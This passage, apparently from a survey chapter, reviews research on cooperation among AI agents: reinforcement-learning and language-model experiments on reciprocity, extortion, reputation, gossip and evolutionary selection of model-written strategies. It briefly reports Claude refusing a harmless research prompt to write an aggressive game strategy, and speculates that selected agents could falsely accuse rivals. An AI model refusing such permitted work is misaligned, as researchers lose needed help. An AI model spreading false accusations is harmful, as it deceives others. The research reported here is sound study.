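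In the last row, every player in a group has the same reward network. Assortment between reward networks is therefore complete (r = 1), so the condition r × b > c reduces to b > c, and any motive that benefits the group as a whole can spread. A company could create similar conditions by running every agent in a team on the same model and keeping the models whose teams perform best.

These agents faced little risk of exploitation. The matchmaker kept agents that cleaned often away from those that never cleaned, and the shared network gave all five players the same motive. Agents also saw each other's rewards exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise, and even deception, to these signals. Until someone tests this, the result is best read as applying only to closed groups.

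### Choosing partners and caring about reputation

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi gave their agents no social motives. Each agent saw what every other agent had done in its last game, chose one, and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. The chosen agent could not refuse. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3.

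When the researchers paired agents at random, all of them learned to defect. With partner choice, average behaviour over 14 runs went through several stages:

1. Agents defected, because they had not yet learned to choose partners well.
2. After about 2,500 rounds of training, they had learned to find cooperators and exploited them.
3. From about 5,000, exploitation declined as more agents learned to retaliate.
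4. By 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and about 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. By 15,000 most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

The ability to recognise cooperators therefore helped exploiters first. Cooperation caught up because cooperators got to play more often, and so had more chances to earn, and because agents kept trying new actions often enough to discover retaliation. Agents with too little random exploration never reached the cooperative stage, even in twice the training time, while those with too much reached it sooner but cooperated less.

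As under image scoring, punishing a defector damaged the punisher's own record, which made others less likely to choose it as a partner. In the third stage, agents that always cooperated earned the most because retaliators protected them and earned less as a result. The final population resisted agents that always defected. But because agents responded only to a partner's last move, none could learn to build a good record and then exploit it by defecting, as a more capable agent might.

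McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, instead built a concern for reputation into the reward. Their agents played a version of Cleanup and lost 2.4 to 3.0 points for each unit by which their cleaning fell below the group average. They also lost 0.16 to 0.20 points, about a fifteenth as much, for each unit above it, to represent a dislike of being taken advantage of.

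The researchers trained 120 agents and recruited 120 people to play the game. Both groups cleaned more and earned more when players could identify each other than when they were anonymous. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, which the model had predicted before the researchers looked for it in the human data. This is good evidence that making contributions visible increases cooperation among agents that already care about them. It cannot show that training would produce this concern, which was built in as a penalty. Without the penalty, an agent would have no reason to clean more when others could identify it.

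### Adapting to a partner within a game

In 2025 the journal PNAS published a special issue on evolutionary game theory and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an article in the issue by García and Traulsen on how the choice of strategies affects models of cooperation. Another article, *Collective cooperative intelligence*, proposes combining the two fields. Much of the theory of collective behaviour simplifies individuals and their environment to keep the mathematics manageable, while simulations of learning agents include this detail but take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret.

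Language models can adapt during a conversation without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ability could replace the special learning method used in LOLA. They used small networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had.

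Cooperation developed between learners, and the researchers reproduced the process in steps. Agents that trained only against the random strategies learned to work out what a partner was doing and adjust within the game, which made them vulnerable to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it, earning about 1.9 per round on the scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with one training method and about 2.25 with another. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both eventually cooperated. The pressure worked because these agents could still adapt, unlike the fixed extortioners in the mathematical models.

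Removing the random strategies made cooperation collapse. More surprisingly, so did telling agents at the start whether their partner was another learner or, if not, which fixed strategy it used. The agents then had no need to test their partner and adapt to it, so the partner had no adaptation to shape. Unlike a name in the reputation models, the label "another learner" comes with no record of past behaviour.

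The trained agents coped well with some unfamiliar partners. Once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected against it. But a partner trained for the purpose can exploit this adaptability. With one of the two training methods, some pairs of extortioners also learned to cooperate but later went back to defecting. The networks were tiny compared with a language model, so it is unclear whether the mechanism works at that scale.

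### Fine-tuning language models in social dilemmas

Language models, by contrast, begin with social norms learned from human text and earlier training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these norms keep the models from learning to act greedily. They further trained several openly available models with standard reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own results. In all three games, the models started out fairly cooperative and became greedy.

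A small incentive was enough to cause this in one of the games. Two agents each claim a share of some items, and if their claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to the first agent and 1 to the second, and ten books with the opposite values. If each agent claims only what it values most, both get 100. If both claim everything, both get 55. If only one claims everything, it gets 105 and its partner gets 50. An agent that shows restraint therefore lowers its own score by 5 and raises its partner's by 50. That makes c/b only 0.1, yet training that ignores the partner's losses still makes agents greedier.

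The greedy models also exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI that was too cooperative when run with little reasoning effort. A model that cooperates because of its general training may therefore be unable to respond well to a partner that doesn't cooperate.

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper relative of LOLA. If A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, training reinforces agent 1's action in round t in proportion to

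A₁(t) + λγ × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds)

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. For example, take λ = γ = 1 and an action that costs agent 1 one unit and gives its partner two. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training makes the generous action more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −5, and training discourages it. Reciprocity is thus part of the learning rule.

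Models trained this way cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy partners. When a naive learner trained against a frozen copy of one, it failed to exploit the copy and became more cooperative. This test is harder than playing against a fixed defector because the learner could search for weaknesses. Training requires access to both agents' rewards. A developer has this access when a model plays against its own current and earlier versions, as here, but rival companies would have to agree to share the information. An agent trained against versions of itself also gets no experience of tactics that only an unrelated model would use.

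Tennant and colleagues changed the reward instead. According to *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a language model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma receives its game payoff plus a weighted score for the morality of its action. The result depends heavily on which actions the score rewards. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a bonus of 1.5 for every act of cooperation makes cooperating worth 0.5 more than defecting in each round. The model then learns to cooperate with everyone, including a partner that always defects and leaves it with a game payoff of 0. If the model receives the bonus only when its partner cooperated in the previous round, it has a reason to stop cooperating with defectors. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports from earlier studies that ethical constraints can increase cooperation while making models easier to exploit.

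Developers can also train a model without having it play the game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of what a purely self-interested player or a morally motivated one would choose. This shows that developers can specify a disposition fairly directly, but the model learns without any pressure from a partner.

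It is uncertain how far these dispositions extend beyond the training games. Tennant and colleagues found that their models behaved similarly in other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that those games were too similar to the training game to establish much. A purchasing agent in a real market negotiates in ordinary language, often without knowing the payoffs, and its developer may have trained it mainly to complete tasks or gain human approval.

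A moral bonus also exists only during training. Once the model is in use, its owner receives only the game payoff and, as with the Samaritan agents, may remove the disposition that the developer trained into it.

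## Experiments that select among strategies written by language models

Companies that deploy an agent usually write a prompt for the model rather than change its weights. Selection can then act on the prompts, because users keep the instructions that work well and drop the others. Several experiments simulate this process. A researcher gives a language model an attitude, such as "aggressive" or "cooperative", and asks it to describe a strategy for a repeated game in words. A model then turns the description into a short program that reads the history of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play one another, and attitudes whose programs score higher become more common.

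Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, chose this design because language models tend to play badly when they choose one move at a time. They may not detect that an opponent is copying them, yet many of the strategies they write include working code for detecting such patterns. People can also read and test a program before they use it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, later applied the design to much larger groups, which is practical because it needs one model call per strategy instead of one per round. They add that the design resembles how people will probably use agents, since busy users will give general directions and won't want to approve every step. The drawback is that the programs cannot communicate with each other or do any new reasoning during a game.

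### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in pairs

In the 2025 experiment, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt described the game. The story prompt disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The self-critique prompt asked the model to list the weaknesses of its first attempt and rewrite it. (Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.)

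Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two cooperators each earned 3 a round. Populations of 12 agents evolved under a Moran process until only one attitude was left. Each agent had an attitude and drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random before every match, so selection could favour aggression in general but not one particularly good aggressive strategy.

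Neutral strategies were almost the same as cooperative ones. Both usually opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat, while aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting. When the population started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 4 to 19 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When it started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, they took over in 35 to 66 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent by chance.

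Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per setting instead of 100. The average payoffs per round explain most of what happened in both studies. The table shows some of these payoffs and how often aggression took over from an initial majority of eight.

| Author of the strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative | Aggression took over |
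|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct prompt | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct prompt | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 2.43 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, story prompt | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 2.57 | 65% |

With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies defected against each other in every round and scored 1. When they played cooperative strategies, both sides scored 1.89 because the cooperative strategies retaliated. Cooperative strategies did better than aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent, and aggressive strategies usually died out even when they started as the majority.

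ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies were harder to displace. They earned 1.81 a round against each other, while a cooperative strategy would have earned 1.55 against them, so aggression was the best reply to aggression. In a population of only aggressive and cooperative agents, the cooperative ones would meet each other often enough to spread once their share exceeded 22 per cent, close to the one-quarter threshold for tit-for-tat among defectors. The actual starting population had eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, and the payoffs imply that all three attitudes earned 1.94 a round. Selection therefore favoured none of them at the start, which fits the result that aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly its initial share.

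The strategies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from story prompts exploited others more successfully. An aggressive strategy earned nearly twice as much as the cooperative strategy it exploited, and cooperative strategies would need to make up about 28 per cent of the population to spread.

### Why self-critique strengthened aggression

Willis and colleagues found that self-critique raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies and warned that this could make aggression more viable in deployed systems. Zúñiga Bolívar measured the effect with an index that divides the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, so 1 means they do equally well. Self-critique raised the index for all four newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the index rose from 0.61 to 0.91, and aggressive strategies won 59 per cent of runs with an aggressive majority, up from 12 per cent.

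The aggressive strategies improved largely by cooperating more. After self-critique, the payoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies against each other rose from 1 to 2.43 a round, which is possible only if they cooperated in most rounds. The gap between the cooperation rates of its aggressive and cooperative strategies shrank from 56 to 16 percentage points. A population of these aggressive strategies still earns about four fifths of what full cooperation would bring, so the larger number of aggressive victories makes the outcome look more harmful than it is, at least for this model.

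The older ChatGPT-4o produced the opposite result. Self-critique made its aggressive strategies earn more against everyone, but it raised the cooperative strategies' payoff against aggressors by even more, from 1.55 to 2.53. Aggression was no longer the best reply to aggression. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, they won less often than before (49 per cent, down from 66), though they won slightly more often from an even start. A higher payoff for aggression is not enough to predict which attitude will spread, because the payoffs of its rivals change too.

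### Noise and aggressive majorities

Both studies also included matches in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite, so at least one of the two moves is reversed in 19 per cent of rounds, or about 190 times in a match. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which aggression took over in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. Each cell gives the figures for the direct, story and self-critique prompts, in that order.

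| Model | Even start, no noise | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |

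With an even starting mix and no noise, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 settings. Neutral strategies won slightly more often in the other two, but they also mostly cooperate.

Noise helped aggression in every setting that started with an even split. When noise was combined with an aggressive majority at the start, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance alone. It exceeded 67 per cent in three settings (77, 73 and 70 per cent). With 500 runs, chance moves such a result by about 2 points either way, so only the 77 and 73 per cent results are clearly above the level expected by chance.

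Noise seems to weaken selection against aggression more than it gives aggression an advantage. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies, written with the direct prompt, earned 2.99 a round with each other when nobody made mistakes but 2.07 with noise, because accidental defections set off retaliation. They apparently lacked the forgiveness of generous tit-for-tat. After self-critique, the payoffs under noise in all four pairings of aggressive and cooperative strategies were between 1.95 and 2.05. Because the payoffs were so similar, the outcome was close to random, and aggressive strategies took over in 37 per cent of runs when they started with a one-third share and 60 per cent when they started with a two-thirds share.

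Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. Without noise, a partner that defects after a long run of cooperation must be trying to exploit you. When accidents are common, an occasional deliberate defection is hard to tell from a mistake, so a mildly aggressive strategy can defect without being punished. Both explanations may be right. It is unclear whether software agents would make a mistake in one move out of ten, though misread messages and failed payments could have the same effect.

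### Differences between models

With the direct prompt and no noise, aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 2 per cent of runs from an even start, almost the same as the 4 per cent for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 14 per cent, significantly higher than for the other three models. Its aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 41 per cent of rounds, so they resembled neutral strategies and lost less by being aggressive.

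Zúñiga Bolívar found that the outcome was more closely related to which company made a model than to the model's generation, but he cautions against treating this as an effect of how companies train their models. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o turned all the strategies into code, whereas in his study each company's own model did this, so a model that writes worse code could seem to have a different disposition. The two Google models also differed a lot from each other.

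The 500 runs also do not make up for having only 25 strategies per attitude. They give a precise answer for one set of strategies, but another set from the same model might behave differently. In the first version of the paper, the choice of strategies did affect the result. One Gemini 3.1 Pro setting accidentally used 7 strategies instead of 75, and the neutral attitude won most often. With the full set, the cooperative attitude won most often.

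### How the length of the game changes survival

A match of 1,000 rounds strongly favours reciprocity, because a partner has so much time to retaliate that the gain from an opening defection is negligible. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used much shorter matches, which ended after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25 in the notation used earlier). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as with 3, 2, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat can resist constant defection only if δ exceeds one half.

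Their agents chose each move separately, after reading the history of the match and the probability that it would end. The main tournaments began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. After every phase, the number of agents of each type changed in proportion to the square of that type's score relative to the average. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had done by the fifth phase.

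| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Copies of Gemini, from 2 | Copies of GPT, from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

In the shortest games, Gemini defected almost every time and GPT almost never did. GPT was extinct by the third phase. The only survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting, so it never cooperates with constant defectors. Selection favoured Gemini, but Gemini's success lowered payoffs across the population, because practically everyone defected and earned about 1 a round instead of the 3 that cooperators would have earned.

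The agents also wrote a short justification for every move. About 95 per cent of Gemini's sampled justifications mentioned the length of the game, as did about 76 per cent of GPT's. Gemini rarely cooperated in the shortest games, and in one case where it did, it had miscalculated the expected length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning guided the move and was not added afterwards. A single error is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's arithmetic can affect whether it cooperates.

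In a separate tournament with long games, the researchers put four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a population with two kinds of classic agent. All three models cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time. After a partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated again in 63 per cent of cases, GPT in 47 per cent and Gemini in 9 per cent. Claude, the most forgiving model, ended with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT.

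These numbers need some caution because the researchers ran each tournament only once and rounded populations to whole agents. A type with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, and about 13 per cent below to lose one. Rounding may therefore have hidden small advantages, which helps to explain why nothing changed in the 25 per cent tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret that result as a stable balance between strategies. The collapse of cooperation in the shortest games, however, is far too large to be a result of rounding.

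### Three games for larger groups

Many situations in which agents may exploit one another involve more than two agents. Willis and colleagues give the example of a shared online service with limited capacity, where each agent can get faster results by sending more requests, until the service slows down for everybody. Their 2026 study uses three repeated games of this kind, in which every agent either cooperates or defects in each round.

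In the public goods game, a cooperator contributes 1 unit, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the n group members. A defector keeps its unit and still gets a share. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of 64, a lone defector earns 2.97 and a lone contributor earns 0.03, so these four payoffs are very close to the 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma.

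The collective risk game has those payoffs. If at least half of the group contributes, the group averts a disaster, contributors earn 2 and the others earn 3. If fewer contribute, contributors earn 0 and the others earn 1. The group does best when exactly half contribute, since further contributions are wasted.

In the shared resource game, agents harvest a stock that grows back, like fish in a lake. If all of them show restraint, they take half the stock each round, it recovers fully, and each agent earns 2 per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If all of them harvest intensively, they permanently deplete the stock in the first round, and each earns only 4 in total.

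Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for each of two attitudes, "collective" and "selfish". The prompts expressed each attitude with four synonyms, such as "altruistic" for collective and "opportunistic" for selfish. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68 per cent of the situations tested, GPT's in 67 per cent and Gemini's in only 39 per cent. Among the selfish strategies, Gemini's cooperated most often, at 14 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT's and 8 per cent for Claude's.

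Before applying any selection, the researchers mixed the two attitudes of a single model in different proportions and measured how well the group did.

- Gemini did best in the public goods game, where even groups with only selfish strategies achieved good results. In the shared resource game it did well with every mix in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 even purely collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.
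- Claude was the most robust in the collective risk game, where it needed only about 40 per cent collective strategies to do well. In the public goods game, its results collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40 per cent.
- GPT collapsed at a similar point in the public goods game. When most of its strategies were selfish, the group did nearly as badly as possible. In the collective risk game, it needed about 45 per cent collective strategies, and Gemini about 50.

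An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, tested GPT 5 Mini in the collective risk game. Some strategies failed by assuming a rota, for example that even-numbered players contribute in even-numbered rounds, and punishing anyone who didn't keep to it. The prompt had said that the players could not communicate, so nobody else knew about the rota.

### What spread when users copied each other

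The researchers then simulated 512 users, spread evenly over the three models and two attitudes. In each generation, the users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Users then copied one another's model and attitude under the pairwise imitation rule, with β = 1. Small random changes kept any combination from disappearing permanently. The table shows the percentage of users with each combination after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

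| Model and attitude | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Shared resource, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Shared resource, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude, selfish | 24 | 31 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Gemini, collective | 17 | 4 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini, selfish | 27 | 13 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
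| GPT, collective | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT, selfish | 9 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 80 | 29 |
| All collective | 40 | 18 | 56 | 11 | 9 | 19 |
| Welfare | 65 | 57 | 91 | 4 | 23 | 15 |

In groups of 64, at least four users in five ended up with selfish agents in every game, and welfare was very low. The score of 23 in the collective risk game is no better than that of a group in which nobody contributes, which is about 24. Such a group scores above zero because the worst possible result is for contributions to fall just short of the threshold, which wastes all of them.

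Welfare was much higher in groups of 4, but the share of collective agents doesn't fully explain why. As with self-critique, the name of an attitude is a poor guide to its results. In the shared resource game, 41 per cent of users had a selfish Gemini agent, but welfare still reached 91 because Gemini's selfish strategies harvest with enough restraint in small groups. When the researchers raised β to 4, selfish Gemini agents spread to 87 per cent of users and welfare rose slightly, to 94.

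Stronger selection made the large groups worse off in two of the games. As β rose from 0.25 to 4, welfare in groups of 64 fell from 19 to 1 in the public goods game and from 24 to 8 in the shared resource game. Welfare hardly changed in the collective risk game, where the groups failed to avert the disaster at every β.

GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both the pairwise and the group experiments, with different results. In pairs, it had the lowest rate of aggressive victories of the four newer models. In large groups, its selfish strategies spread the most in the public goods and collective risk games. Its strategies may have behaved similarly in both settings. With the direct prompt, its aggressive strategies defected almost constantly in pairs, which made them easy to recognise and gave them a payoff of about 1 per round. In a large group, other players can't single out a constant defector, so the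 same behaviour is more successful. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts differed and, in pairs, the model's strategies played only each other.

### Why reciprocity fails in large anonymous groups

After each round of the group games, an agent learns how many others cooperated but not which ones. It can therefore retaliate only by withholding its contribution from everyone, including those who cooperated.

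In the public goods game, an agent that stops contributing saves 1 unit and loses its own share of the doubled contribution, 2/n, so it gains 1 − 2/n. Each other agent that stops contributing in response costs it 2/n. To cancel the gain from one round of defection, the number of others who must withhold their contributions for a round is

n/2 − 1

which is 1 in a group of 4 and 31 in a group of 64. In the large group, half of the members would have to stop cooperating to punish one defector, and the rest would suffer just as much as the defector does.

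A strategy must also specify how many defectors to tolerate. The most typical of GPT's collective strategies contributes as long as at least half of the group contributed in the last round. In a group of 64, up to 32 free riders can then each earn 1 more than every contributor in every round without any reaction. If contributions drop below half, all agents with this strategy stop at once, and none starts again until the others do. A stricter rule would let a single defector end cooperation in the whole group. Gemini's typical collective strategy has a similar threshold, but after stopping it tries again with a 50 per cent chance each round, so cooperation can resume.

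Another problem with the collective risk game is that a contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short of the threshold. If every other agent contributes with probability one half, this happens 38 per cent of the time in a group of 4 and 10 per cent of the time in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users have collective agents, one in 16 random groups of 4 consists entirely of collective agents, and such groups can do so well that their members are copied widely. A random group of 64 would almost never have only collective agents. Each agent also makes up a quarter of a group of 4, so its attitude noticeably affects whether the others keep cooperating. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 made almost no difference, which suggests that collective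 agents did not depend on a lucky run of partners.

### Limits of the experiments

All the studies with written strategies impose attitudes through the prompt. Users are more likely to ask for a cheap flight or a fast delivery than for a "selfish" agent, and it is hard to say which attitude such requests correspond to. Wording can also have unexpected effects. When told to be "collective" in the shared resource game, all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those prompted by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

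Selection is also limited because no new strategies arise during it. In the group games, a user who copies a successful peer gets the same model and attitude but draws a strategy at random. An individual strategy therefore cannot spread, even if it is exceptionally good at exploiting others or is cooperative and unusually hard to exploit. A real company could copy the whole program, which could speed up selection for either exploitation or cooperation, but the experiments cannot show which.

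Chance strongly affects the results of the pairwise studies because each population has only 12 agents, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for large populations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents won 12 per cent of runs when they started as eight of the 12, even though they initially earned 40 per cent less than the cooperative agents. In a market with thousands of agents, that disadvantage would almost certainly eliminate them. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents would take over such a market nearly every time if the cooperative agents started below the threshold, and almost never if the cooperative agents started well above it.

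The group study has enough agents, but it used the companies' smaller models and assumes users care only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or find switching inconvenient, which would weaken selection. A stronger test would copy whole programs and let the models rewrite them between generations, after seeing how well the programs had done.

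## Experiments with language-model agents under reputation systems, mediators and contracts

In other experiments, models choose each move after reading what has happened so far, instead of writing a program in advance. The populations are smaller, but researchers can test arrangements that depend on language, such as gossip, a mediator whose rule the agents write themselves, or a contract they vote on.

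### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) made an early attempt to apply selection to language-model agents. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of the donor game, with a new partner each round. A donor could give away any share of what it held, and the recipient received twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw what share its partner had last given and to whom, what that earlier recipient had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors for the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

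Cooperation grew over the generations with Claude, declined with GPT-4o and showed no clear trend with Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes plot average final resources on scales that end at 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. These scores exaggerate the differences between the models, because every gift doubles and the recipient can pass it on. Donors who are about four times as generous can produce a score 150 times higher. If all donors gave away 20 per cent of their holdings each time, agents would finish with 37 units on average, compared with about 600 at 55 per cent, about 5,400 at 80 per cent and the maximum of 30,720 at 100 per cent.

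The Claude runs also varied, with cooperation taking off in three and failing in two. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity below which a population is bound to end in mutual defection. That would fit the thresholds in the mathematical models, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the two least generous runs would be the two that failed one time in ten.

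In a variant of the game, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents ended up somewhat richer on average than without this option, Gemini's much poorer, and GPT-4o's about the same. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.7 per cent, and Claude's in 0.06 per cent. Claude's agents punished so rarely that they can hardly have removed many defectors this way. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the improvement may have been partly luck, since Claude's runs still varied widely.

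It is unclear how much selection contributed to the trend. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In Claude's best run, donations rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation. New agents made up half of each generation, so they could have produced this rise by giving only 8.7 per cent more than the survivors, even if the experimenters had picked the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out such a bias in new agents, and describe the survival advantage of generous Claude agents as quite weak. A control group with random survival would separate the effect of selection from that of the bias, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in a different setting.

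### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record of past donations, but in a real market, agents may have to rely on what others tell them. Zhu and colleagues, whose analysis showed when gossip can sustain cooperation, also tested gossip on eight models. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. After each donation decision, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a short public message about the donor. Later donors could read all earlier messages.

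The table shows how often donors helped when agents believed the game would continue indefinitely, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
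| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model. The bottom three results are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so agents probably cooperated almost fully in some runs while cooperation collapsed in others. Each agent made only four donations per run, which is too few to show whether cooperation would have lasted.

When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the models that reason at length before answering mostly refused to help, even with gossip. The theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, which removes the reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Some of the chat models, which answer more directly, still helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, not necessarily less cooperative.

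When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance which digit was good, and some models did worse even with an agreed meaning. The agents coped fairly well with liars. In one test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience.

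Selection, which Zhu and colleagues did not apply, could make honest gossip harder to sustain. In their game, a recipient gains nothing by lying about a donor it will never meet again. But if users kept only the highest-earning agents, an agent would improve its relative position by falsely accusing a rival, because this would reduce the rival's income but not the accuser's.

### How models judge a refusal to help

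An agent that refuses to help a cheat needs other agents to see the refusal as justified. Pires and colleagues measured how 21 models judge such cases, using 43,200 short scenarios in which one person (the donor) helps or refuses to help another (the recipient). The scenarios varied the names, the setting and the stakes, such as money or food. Each model was given its earlier opinion of the recipient and had to label the donor good or bad.

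Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but they disagreed about whether refusing was acceptable. Most models therefore fell between image scoring, which counts every refusal as bad, and simple standing, which excuses refusals to help bad people. Within most model families, larger and newer versions were closer to simple standing, which supports cooperation better than image scoring if everyone shares the same record.

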